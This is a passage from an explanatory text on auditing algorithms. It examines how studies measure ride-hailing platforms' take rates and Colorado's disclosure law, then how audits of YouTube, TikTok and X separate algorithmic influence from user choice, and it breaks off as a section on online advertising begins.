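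Discounts can matter just as much. If an app lists a ride at £20, takes £4 off as a promotion and pays the driver £14, the platform's share is 30 percent of the listed price (£6 of £20) but only 12.5 percent of what the passenger paid (£2 of £16). With an £8 promotion, the passenger's £12 wouldn't cover the driver's pay, and the platform's share of the price paid would be about −17 percent. An auditor who removes trips with a negative share will report a higher average than one who keeps them.

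### Averaging over trips or over money

A platform that takes £1 of a £10 fare and £20 of a £40 fare has take rates of 10 and 50 percent, which average 30 percent. But it has kept £21 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 42 percent. The two averages are related:

Share of all the money = average take rate per trip + (covariance of take rate and fare ÷ average fare)

The covariance is the average, across trips, of each trip's difference from the average take rate multiplied by its difference from the average fare. Here it is (−0.2 × −£15 + 0.2 × £15) / 2 = £3. Dividing by the average fare of £25 gives 0.12, which is the 12-point gap between the two figures. If more expensive trips have higher take rates, the covariance is positive, and the average take rate per trip is lower than the platform's share of total fares.

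The platform's average share per trip describes individual rides, while its share of total fares shows how the platform and its drivers divide the revenue. Both measures are useful, but they can't be compared.

### FairFare's 30 percent

The *FairFare* researchers calculated Uber's take rate on each ride by dividing its fees by the passenger's price, excluding the tip. They removed cancelled rides, food deliveries, incomplete records and rides with negative take rates. The average take rate across the remaining 76,625 rides by the 45 Colorado drivers was 30 percent. *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025), an article on the journal version, gives the same average and reports rates as low as 10 percent on some rides and as high as 80 percent on a few.

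The team also published dollar averages. The mean price was $24.71, including $7.44 in Uber's fees, $13.60 in base pay for the driver and a $2.82 tip. The remaining $0.85 was probably for items such as tolls and taxes. Without the tip, the mean price was $21.89.

| Formula | Calculation | Take rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's fees ÷ price without the tip | $7.44 ÷ $21.89 | 34% |
| Everything except the driver's pay ÷ price without the tip | $8.29 ÷ $21.89 | 38% |

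The calculation with Uber's fees uses the researchers' own definition but gives 34 percent instead of 30. The most likely reason is that they averaged the take rates of individual rides, whereas dividing the average dollar amounts gives Uber's share of all the money. Another possibility is that they forgot to subtract the tip, since $7.44 ÷ $24.71 is 30.1 percent. But the same mistake would give 34 percent for rides with surge pricing, and the researchers report 31.

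The findings on particular kinds of ride also depend on the choice between the most common take rate and the average. The researchers concluded that Uber keeps a larger share of airport and surge fares. The most common take rate was 39 percent on surge rides and 27 percent on others, but the average for surge rides was only one percentage point above the average for all rides. On airport rides, the most common rate was slightly higher than on other rides, but the average was slightly lower than for all rides, so the evidence that Uber keeps a larger share of airport fares is weak.

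The labour news outlet More Perfect Union had earlier reported much higher preliminary figures. It quoted Samantha Dalal, one of the researchers, as saying that the most common take rate was about 53 percent with surge pricing and 46 percent without. The dollar averages published later give 55 and 43 percent if Uber's share includes everything except base pay, even tips. The preliminary calculation may therefore have counted tips as Uber's money, although a different set of drivers or dates could also explain why its figures were higher.

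FairFare's average also doesn't show how much the take rate changed over time. The weekly rate peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24 percent in 2024. Drivers guessed that Uber was taking 55 percent and thought 21 percent would be fair, while the researchers put the actual rate at 33 percent for this comparison. By December 2025, Schwarz reports, FairFare had collected four million rides from more than a thousand accounts. Estimates from that data for each state and year would be much more informative than a single average for 45 people.

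### The UK after dynamic pricing

Uber used to take a fixed share of British fares, first 20 and later 25 percent. In the drivers' files that Binns and colleagues analysed, the mean take rate after dynamic pricing was still 25 percent, but the median was 29. The mean can be lower than the median because Uber loses money on some trips. For example, if it takes 30 percent on nine trips and loses 20 percent on the tenth, the mean is 25 percent and the median is 30. Binns and colleagues included loss-making trips and FairFare removed them, which explains part of the gap between their 25 percent and FairFare's 30.

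Uber had told the press that its share was stable when averaged over a week, and the mean supports that. Individual drivers' results varied more. Only 46 percent kept an average of at least 75 percent of the fare, and Uber took more than half on some trips. *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, from the San Francisco Public Press, reports that Uber's cut "ranged from 29% to more than 50% per ride", but 29% was the median, not the minimum.

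Binns and colleagues also found that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. Part of this pattern is automatic when fares and pay vary separately. If a driver gets £10 for each of two trips, and the passengers pay £12 and £16, Uber's share must be larger on the £16 trip. But drivers also earned less per minute on the trips where Uber's share was highest, which this arithmetic can't explain. The researchers' chart shows fares per minute, but if the pattern also holds for whole fares, Uber's share of all fares combined must be above 25 percent.

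They also calculated how much Uber kept per hour of trip time after paying the driver. This rose 38 percent, from £8.47 in January 2020–February 2022 to £11.70 in March 2023–October 2024. The amount isn't profit, because Uber has other costs. If the figures aren't adjusted for inflation, rising prices account for some of the increase.

The two periods are a year apart because the fare field changed meaning in February 2022. Until then, it had contained the passenger's price, and a separate commission charge had matched Uber's published rate. The commission charges disappeared that month, when Uber changed its payment system after a UK Supreme Court ruling so that passengers paid Uber instead of the driver. The study therefore has no take rates for the year just before dynamic pricing and can't show whether Uber's share had already begun to change.

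Even in the usable years, the files had no code linking each payment to its trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. They checked with drivers and passengers that the fare field was correct, but a wrongly matched payment could still make a take rate look extreme.

Uber now gives British drivers a weekly average take rate, from which it subtracts passenger promotions and third-party fees. Binns and colleagues did not subtract promotions, arguing that the full price is Uber's real valuation of the trip. The price the passenger paid is the better starting point for a study of how passengers' money is shared. Reporting the take rate on both prices would show how much of the driver's pay Uber funded through promotions.

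### Receipts in Portland and trip data from Oregon

For its in-person test, Consumer Reports brought together volunteer riders and union-affiliated drivers in Portland, Oregon. The riders requested trips until the app matched them with one of these drivers. Comparing both sides' receipts measures the split directly, without relying on fields whose meaning might change. But the published range of 43 to 49.5 percent doesn't separate Uber from Lyft, and the article doesn't state how many pairs of receipts it covers.

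On six trips, the driver Mohamed Drissi received $66.73, Uber $58.41, and the city and airport $16.66. According to the article, passengers paid about $126, but these amounts add up to $141.80, so the $126 apparently leaves out government fees. Uber's share is 47 percent without those fees and 41 percent with them. Derek Kravitz, the reporter, told The Capitol Forum that the investigation treated government fees as a third part of the fare, separate from the driver's and the platform's.

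The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, the Princeton-based group behind FairFare, also analysed Oregon trip data for Consumer Reports. It calculated that Uber took an average of 44 percent of what riders paid and Lyft 52 percent. Both figures are well above the group's 30 percent for Colorado, but that average goes back to 2017 and covers only Uber. The article doesn't explain how the Oregon analysis treated fees, discounts or loss-making trips, so readers can't tell how much of the gap reflects a difference between the states.

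### Three drivers over nine years

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School used records from three Uber drivers with over 50,000 trips between them. According to FeedBagel's summary, *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*, the study covered nine years in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, and Uber's share rose over that period from about 15–20 percent to more than 50 percent in some cities. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reports that the gap between fares and pay began to widen when Uber cut payouts in 2019 and grew sharply in 2022 after Uber switched to upfront pricing.

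These records can show how the three drivers' own terms changed, but not what share Uber takes nationally. Records from three cities are not enough to support Consumer Reports' statement that Uber takes more than half "in many cities".

Consumer Reports also cites Sherman's finding that Uber's share rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 42 percent by the end of 2024. In FairFare's Colorado data, Uber's share fell over roughly the same period. Uber may have set different terms in different markets, or the mix of drivers and rides in FairFare's data may have changed. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) used a larger dataset, drivers' tax data on more than 1.4 million trips, and found that the amount Uber took rose from $4.69 per trip in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when its average share was 35 percent. This suggests that Uber's share may have grown in Seattle too, but the dollar increase alone doesn't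 show that, because fares may also have risen.

### Insurance and pickup distance

Uber and Lyft object most strongly to counting insurance as part of their share. Uber told Consumer Reports that states require it to insure rides and that the money pays claims. It says that insurance took 14 percent of the average fare in Colorado in December 2025, 15 percent in Texas, 17 percent in Florida and 31 percent in California. After deducting insurance, Uber puts its average share at around 20 percent nationally. Lyft told Consumer Reports that its share was "significantly lower than 30%".

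Sherman called leaving insurance out "very misleading", and other experts told Consumer Reports that insurance is an ordinary cost of doing business. They also noted that both companies have set up their own insurance subsidiaries, which hold billions of dollars for claims. Money that a platform pays to its own insurer initially stays within the corporate group, although much of it may later go to people injured in accidents.

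The share before insurance is the relevant figure for a driver, because it shows how much of the fare goes to someone else, but it is a poor measure of the platform's profit. If accident claims rise and the platform raises fares to cover them, the take rate goes up even if the company's profit does not. Uber says that its insurance cost per trip has risen by more than 50 percent over the past few years. On a $20 fare, an increase from $2 to $3 would add five points to the take rate if the fare stayed the same and the driver's pay fell by a dollar. Insurance could therefore account for part of the rise that Sherman found. The clearest solution is to publish the share both before and after insurance, with insurance shown separately.

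Subtracting insurance brings some of the estimates close to Uber's. In FairFare's data, Uber's fees came to 34 percent of the money. These fees must include most of the insurance, because only $0.85 of the average price is otherwise unexplained. Subtracting Colorado's 14 percent for insurance leaves about 20 percent. This check is rough because most of the rides took place years before December 2025, and insurance was probably cheaper at the time of those rides. The same adjustment can't explain Sherman's highest figures, because take rates above 50 percent in Texas and Florida would still be above 33 percent after insurance is subtracted.

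Uber's other objection concerns the Portland test. A driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pickup, while the passenger's price is fixed before the app finds a driver. Because the test put riders and drivers within a few feet of each other, drivers earned almost nothing for reaching the passenger, and Uber's share was unusually high. This criticism is sound, but Uber doesn't say how large the effect was. On Drissi's six trips, pickup pay would have had to be about $3.50 higher per trip to bring Uber's share down to 30 percent.

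Consumer Reports replied that its result was similar to those of other studies. That is a reasonable answer to this objection, because the Oregon analysis and Sherman's study used trip records instead of staged meetings and also found shares well above 40 percent. It doesn't answer the objection about insurance, which applies to those studies too.

A driver's calculated share of the fare depends on whether external fees are subtracted first. In 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70 percent of what riders paid each week "after external fees". If a driver's riders pay $300 in a week and external fees are $90, the driver is guaranteed 70 percent of the remaining $210. That is $147, or 49 percent of what riders paid.

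### Colorado's disclosure law

FairFare's data helped organisers argue for the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) while it was being negotiated with ride-hailing companies. The law requires the companies to disclose fares and pay, and regulates how they suspend drivers. Two union organisers told the researchers that the data gave them a clearer idea of what to ask for. Rides with take rates of 80 percent or more were especially useful because they supported drivers' stories, while the average tended to hide such cases.

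The researchers could not trace any wording in the law to their data. They first wrote that organisers credited FairFare with influencing the bill's language and passage, but the journal version of *FairFare* mentions only "state-level advocacy". The later wording fits the evidence better, because that evidence comes from interviews with two people from a partner organisation that wanted to keep working with the team. The law also omits a minimum rate and a limit on the platform's share, which would have changed drivers' pay more directly.

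Since 1 February 2025, a company has had to show the driver these details before the driver accepts a ride:

- the pay without tips, and any tip the passenger has already chosen
- the distance and direction to the destination
- the estimated miles and minutes, including the journey to the pickup

After the ride, a single screen must show what the passenger paid, what the driver earned and the tip. The company must also send the driver a copy that stays available for at least a year. Passengers must see the fare and the driver's pay before the app asks them for a tip. Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* reports that the researchers are using FairFare data to study whether this disclosure makes passengers tip more.

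The screen makes it easy to calculate a take rate, but the result can be misleading. Suppose a passenger pays $30 before the tip, including a $3 toll and a $1 state fee. The driver earns $16 and gets the $3 toll back. Under the law, the passenger's total includes the toll but the driver's pay does not, so the screen shows $30 and $16, an apparent take rate of 47 percent. Excluding the toll and the fee, the take rate is 38 percent ($10 of $26). Neither figure separates out insurance.

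Uber had taken part in negotiating the bill, but sued three weeks before these rules took effect, arguing that they violated its right to free speech. Colorado Politics (2025) reported that a federal judge refused to block them, citing several problems with Uber's case, including which officials it had sued. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reported in November that Uber and the state had settled on undisclosed terms.

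The law also created a source of data that doesn't depend on volunteers. From 1 August 2026, companies must report to the state's labour division twice a year on a representative sample of one in every thousand trips, or a smaller sample if the division allows it. For each sampled trip, they must report what the passenger paid, the driver's pay, tips, tolls and the miles driven to the pickup. These reports are public records, but before releasing them the division must remove details that identify drivers and let the company object.

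It is not yet clear whether the reports confirm FairFare's results. The published 30 percent describes much older rides, so a fair comparison would use FairFare rides from the same months as the reports, and apply the same formula and the same rule on loss-making trips to both. An auditor could also use the sample to test Uber's objection to the Portland experiment by comparing take rates on trips with short and long pickups. The sample can't settle the dispute over insurance, because the law doesn't require companies to report what they spent on it.

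## Auditing recommendation systems

Watch histories leave out the videos a viewer ignored, much as pay records often leave out the jobs a driver turned down, so they mix what the algorithm offered with what the person chose. Suppose YouTube shows two users 400 thumbnails each in a week, and each user opens 20 videos, eight of them about dieting. Diet videos make up 160 of the first user's thumbnails but only 20 of the second's. The two histories look identical, although the first user chose diet videos roughly in proportion to how often they appeared, and the second opened them at eight times the first user's rate.

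A log of every thumbnail shown to two users would reveal that one got more diet videos than the other, but not why. She may have watched dozens of them the month before. To separate the algorithm's influence from hers, an auditor has to estimate what she would have seen or watched under a different algorithm, or without one.

### Amplification depends on the baseline

Engagement is what people do in response to their exposure, such as clicking, watching, liking or sharing. An algorithm amplifies a type of content if it gives that content a larger share of exposure than some baseline would:

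Amplification = (share of exposure under the algorithm ÷ share under the baseline) − 1

Say 24 percent of the posts in someone's ranked feed are political.

| Baseline | Political share of the baseline | Amplification of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts the user follows | 20% | 24 ÷ 20 − 1 = +20% |
| Random sample of all public posts that day | 30% | 24 ÷ 30 − 1 = −20% |

Both results are correct. The first measures how ranking changes the mix of posts a user would get from the accounts they chose. The second compares the feed with what everyone on the platform posts. A claim that a platform "amplifies politics" therefore means little unless the auditor states the baseline.

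A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often. If a newspaper posts 50 times a day and a friend posts once, the newspaper will fill most of the feed.

### Volunteer reports and a test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla asked YouTube users to install an extension called RegretsReporter and report videos they wished they hadn't watched. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* covers 3,362 reports from July 2020 to May 2021, and 71 percent of them concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) cites YouTube's own figure that recommendations account for 70 percent of viewing time. If that share also held for the volunteers, recommended videos would make up about 70 percent of the reports even if they were no worse than other videos.

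In a more useful comparison from the same project, Daily Dot reports that volunteers were 40 percent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people search for things they already want, so even a good recommendation system would probably do worse than search on this measure. Only 1,662 of the extension's 37,380 users sent a report.

The reports are better evidence of what kinds of harmful video YouTube recommends. Research assistants from the University of Exeter helped Mozilla check the reported videos against YouTube's rules. Among the videos they thought YouTube should not host or recommend, misinformation was the most common problem, according to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*. Wu and Xian point out that users may blame the wrong cause for what they see, but that even one person's evidence of harm is valuable.

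Mozilla's next project was a randomised experiment, which is much better at identifying causes. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) recruited 22,722 volunteers to test whether YouTube's feedback buttons stop unwanted recommendations. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*. In a control group, the button did nothing. Mozilla collected data on almost 568 million recommended videos, and researchers reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos.

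Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports the share of unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |

For every 100 unwanted recommendations the control group received, a similar group using "Dislike" would still receive 88. Mozilla's summary page, *Does this button work?*, says the controls "really don't" work. That is fair for the first two controls but too strong for "Don't recommend channel".

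YouTube objected that Mozilla had not considered how the controls work, according to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*. The objection has some merit, since a button meant to block one channel hasn't failed if another channel's video on the same subject appears. It is a weaker defence of "Not interested", which most people would expect to prevent more than one unwanted recommendation in nine. Fortune's *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* (2022) quotes YouTube's help page, which says only that users can "influence" their recommendations, a low standard that all four buttons meet.

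### Logs that separate exposure from choice

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the results pages that Google showed people during two American election seasons. They collected 105,327 pages from 276 participants in 2018 and 227,659 from 459 in 2020. They also recorded which results people followed and which other sites they visited.

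The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| What the researchers measured | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: news sites in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows: results people opened | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement: news sites visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

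For comparison, the scores of Fox News and the more right-wing Breitbart differ by 0.134. Google showed the two groups fairly similar sources, but the groups then chose sources that differed more. The small differences in exposure largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for demographics and search terms.

Unreliable news sites appeared on about 2 percent of the average participant's results pages in 2018 and on 0.7 percent in 2020. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't let platforms like Google "off the hook". That is reasonable, because a search engine can send many people to an unreliable site even if it treats Democrats and Republicans alike.

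The view that users are in control is also more likely to hold for search, where people type what they want, than for YouTube's recommendations, which appear without a request. Chen and colleagues studied these recommendations between July and December 2020 with 1,181 people from a YouGov survey, who installed an extension that saved the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

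Only 15 percent of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and only 6 percent watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views came from people who already subscribed to the channel or to another of the same type.

To measure how often YouTube led people down a "rabbit hole" towards more extreme videos, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn.

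| Condition, added to those above it | Participants who met it at least once |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% |

The researchers emphasise the 3 percent, which is a lower bound, but the first row also matters. Between 15 and 21 percent of participants watched an alternative or extremist video, depending on how much the two audiences overlapped, so between a third and a half of those viewers followed a recommendation to one at least once.

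The last two conditions treat a subscription as evidence that the person wanted such videos. But if YouTube recommended an extremist channel to someone in 2018 and they subscribed, the study would count their viewing in 2020 as their own choice.

In 2019, YouTube announced changes to reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, and claimed the changes had halved the viewing time from such recommendations. An earlier *Systematic review* found that six of seven studies on extremist content implicated YouTube's recommendations. The rarity of rabbit holes in 2020 fits YouTube's claim, but Chen and colleagues had no data from before the changes, so they couldn't test it.

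YouTube also said that borderline videos get most of their views through links from other platforms. In the study, 52 percent of views of alternative videos and 47 percent of views of extremist videos came from outside YouTube. These figures roughly support the company's claim, but 42 percent of views of mainstream news channels also came from outside YouTube, so extremist videos weren't very unusual in this respect.

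### Donated TikTok histories

TikTok's watch histories record exposure better than YouTube's do. The Washington Post collected six months of histories from about 1,100 users and built a database of roughly 15 million videos, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*. iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) notes that the histories did not show which videos users had marked "Not Interested".

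The newspaper concluded from nearly 900 of these histories that mental health videos were "stickier" than videos about politics, cats or Taylor Swift. Briefly's *Getting stuck in the mental health section of the TikTok algorithm* explains that watching one was more likely to lead to more, and that they were harder to get rid of afterwards. The comparison shows that TikTok doesn't respond to every interest in the same way, but people may also respond differently to each topic. Someone going through a depression may watch mental health videos to the end for weeks, while someone who enjoys a cat video may skip the next three. An auditor could test whether TikTok itself favours mental health videos by having sock puppets watch videos on both topics for the same number of seconds.

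The newspaper also found that light users' daily viewing rose from 32 to 71 minutes over five months, while heavy users' viewing stayed at around four hours (Gallagher, *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, 2025). This could mean that the algorithm gradually draws people in. But if the analysts classified people by their viewing at the start, some of the rise would have occurred anyway. A person who usually watches for 50 minutes a day but watched for only 20 in a busy first week would count as a light user, then appear to increase their viewing when they returned to their usual amount. People who lost interest and deleted the app were also unlikely to donate a history.

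Instagram is harder to audit with donated data. Its export files left out reels when Karnam and colleagues tested them, and AlgorithmWatch had to end its browser-extension project.

### Bots that replay real histories

If a sock puppet follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos, the algorithm isn't necessarily responsible, because a real person with the same history might have picked even more partisan ones. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed bots to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

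The researchers chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two histories consisted almost entirely of centrist news and other ordinary videos, and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four bots. One bot then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. The second always chose the top "up next" recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the home page. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories because YouTube's recommendations vary by chance.

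They gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel, with zero as neutral, and defined the user's preference as:

Preference = average score of the real user's videos − average score of the rule-following bot's videos

If the real user's videos average 0.12 and the bot's average 0.07, the preference is 0.05, which means the person chose videos that were more partisan than those the recommendations would have supplied. The average preference was positive under all three rules. For "up next", it was an estimated 0.029 for a user with no far-right videos among their first 60 and rose by about 0.003 for each one, so it would be about 0.09 for a user with 20. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderated what people watched.

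The way they selected histories may exaggerate this. They classified each history by all 120 videos, including the 60 that represented the user's later choices. Picking histories with a lot of far-right content therefore favours people who happened to watch more of it in the second half. Classifying histories by the first 60 videos alone would avoid the problem.

Recommendations can also be moderate on average and still include a steady supply of extreme videos. Suppose three of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right. A bot choosing at random picks one of them a tenth of the time, but a committed viewer can pick one every time. Chen and colleagues found that 41 percent of the recommendations beside extremist videos were for other extremist videos, so people who wanted more had plenty to choose from.

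In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but took longer to fade from the home page, especially for bots with a long far-right history. A user who stops clicking on far-right videos can therefore clear most of them from the sidebar fairly quickly.

Audits using ordinary sock puppets have had similar results on YouTube. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, as very right-wing puppets followed successive recommendations, the average slant of the videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. For very left-wing puppets, it went from −0.75 to −0.79. The recommendations became more extreme, but by much less than the popular idea of a rabbit hole suggests.

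### Ranked and chronological feeds for the same users

Twitter offered a chronological feed, which auditors could compare with its ranked feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) collected tweets for 806 users in February 2023. For each user, it gathered the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, so they couldn't easily tell which feed each one came from.

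Ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side.

Participants rated ranked tweets slightly higher than chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), which gives a little support to the idea that Twitter's ranking shows people what they want. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. People may click on angry political tweets even when they would rather have seen something else.

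Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents barely changed. Asking users what they want would therefore make a feed more pleasant, but might leave it more one-sided. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

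The comparison controls for whom each person follows, but the algorithm may have influenced that too. If Twitter's ranking showed someone an angry commentator's tweets in 2021 and they followed him, his tweets would appear in the chronological feed in 2023. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline can't account for this.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility directly in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. X let users choose between the feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. Some participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds.

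Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed was 20 percent more likely to show conservative posts and 3 percent more likely to show liberal ones. Posts by political activists appeared 27 percent more often, and posts by news organisations 58 percent less often. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) also found fewer news links in Twitter's ranked timeline. Part of that difference may be because news organisations post so often.

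The effect depended on which feed people had used before. Among the 1,206 who started with the chronological feed, those the researchers switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on a combined index. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views. Sample size alone doesn't explain the difference, since this group was three times as large.

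The researchers' explanation is that people who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and would still see their posts after leaving it. Conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60 percent) higher for people who switched to the ranked feed than for those who didn't. This result comes from the small group who ran the extension, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but it shows how an algorithm can change the baseline that auditors use to judge it. If conservative accounts' share of someone's chronological feed rises from 15 to 24 percent, and their share of the ranked feed is 26 percent, an auditor would calculate amplification of 8 percent, but it would be 73 percent compared with the original chronological feed.

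The same explanation may account for a well-known result on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Like the users in the half of the X experiment that found no effect, these users had already been on ranked feeds for years, so the ranking may have influenced them before the study began.

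Gauthier and colleagues couldn't randomise which feed people had used before the study. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers didn't measure. Adjusting for demographics did not remove the asymmetry. The results also describe X in 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump.

### Reordering a live feed

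Switching from one feed to another changes many things at once, so it can't show which posts caused an effect. A browser extension can change one type of post and leave the rest alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

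When a participant opened X in a browser, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The server then returned the posts in a new order, which added about three seconds the first time the feed loaded.

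The researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others'. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full supply of posts. Three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience, so most were probably not tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

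| Experiment | Participants | Change in exposure to flagged posts | Change in warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) |
| More flagged posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 degrees (95% interval −4.8 to −0.2) |

Warmth here is a rating from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. This comparison conveys the size of the changes and doesn't mean that using the extension for a week would undo three years of polarisation. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment, and the ranges include effects close to zero. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but not afterwards.

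Because the experiment assigned people at random, it is strong evidence that seeing more hostile posts worsened their feelings about the other party. It doesn't measure the effect of X's algorithm, because the control groups also used the ranked feed. To estimate that effect from these results, an auditor would need to know how many more flagged posts X's ranking shows than some baseline. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile posts in 2023, though their study defined hostility differently.

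Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed had no effect on hostility between parties. This does not necessarily contradict the extension study, because switching feeds changed a wide mix of posts, while the extension removed nearly all the posts most likely to provoke hostility. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people for whom at least 5 percent of the feed was political. Someone whose feed is mostly football would probably notice even less change in their feelings about politics.

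Platforms might worry that a less hostile feed would drive users away. The study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but it was too small to rule out modest losses. For example, the repost rate was 1.07 percent among participants who saw more flagged posts and 0.52 percent in the control group, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant. Stray and colleagues' much larger feed-ranking experiment is more likely to detect such effects.

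The technique lets researchers run experiments without a platform's permission, but only on people who use the site in a browser. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, says platforms rarely give that permission.

### How much is the algorithm's doing?

Evidence from 2020 to 2022 suggests that people watched extremist videos on YouTube mainly by choice. A few people did most of the viewing, they usually already subscribed to such channels, and recommendations rarely led others to the videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* adds experimental evidence that briefly seeing one-sided recommendations does little to change people's views.

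Subscriptions are weaker evidence of independent choice than the YouTube studies assume. On X, the algorithm changed whom people followed within seven weeks. YouTube's recommendations could have changed users' subscriptions in the same way for years before Chen and colleagues began recording. To settle this, an auditor would have to recruit new YouTube users, record everything YouTube offered them from the first day, and randomly hide recommendations from half of them.

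The X data allow a rough comparison of the effects of whom people follow and how the algorithm ranks posts. In the chronological feed, 5.4 percent of the political posts that Democrats saw were conservative, compared with 52.4 percent for Republicans and independents, a gap of 47 points. In the ranked feed, the figures were 9.3 and 54.2 percent, a gap of 45 points. Whom people followed therefore accounts for nearly all the difference between the two groups' feeds. The algorithm made both groups' feeds more conservative by two to four points.

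TikTok's main feed depends much less on whom a person follows, so a chronological baseline is less informative. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) used sock puppets instead. In 381 runs across New York, Texas and Georgia, the puppets encountered more than 340,000 videos over 27 weeks, and the recommendations leaned Republican. The researchers controlled what the puppets watched, so differences in human taste can't explain the skew, but differences in the videos might. An algorithm that simply promotes popular videos will favour whichever party's supporters make more of them. Voters would see the skew in either case, but a regulator who wanted TikTok to correct it would need to know its cause.

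## Auditing online advertising

Whether a user sees an ad depends on the advertiser as well as on the platform's algorithm and the user's own behaviour. If a job ad reaches mostly men, the auditor has to find out whether the advertiser's targeting or the platform's delivery was responsible.

### How an ad reaches a person

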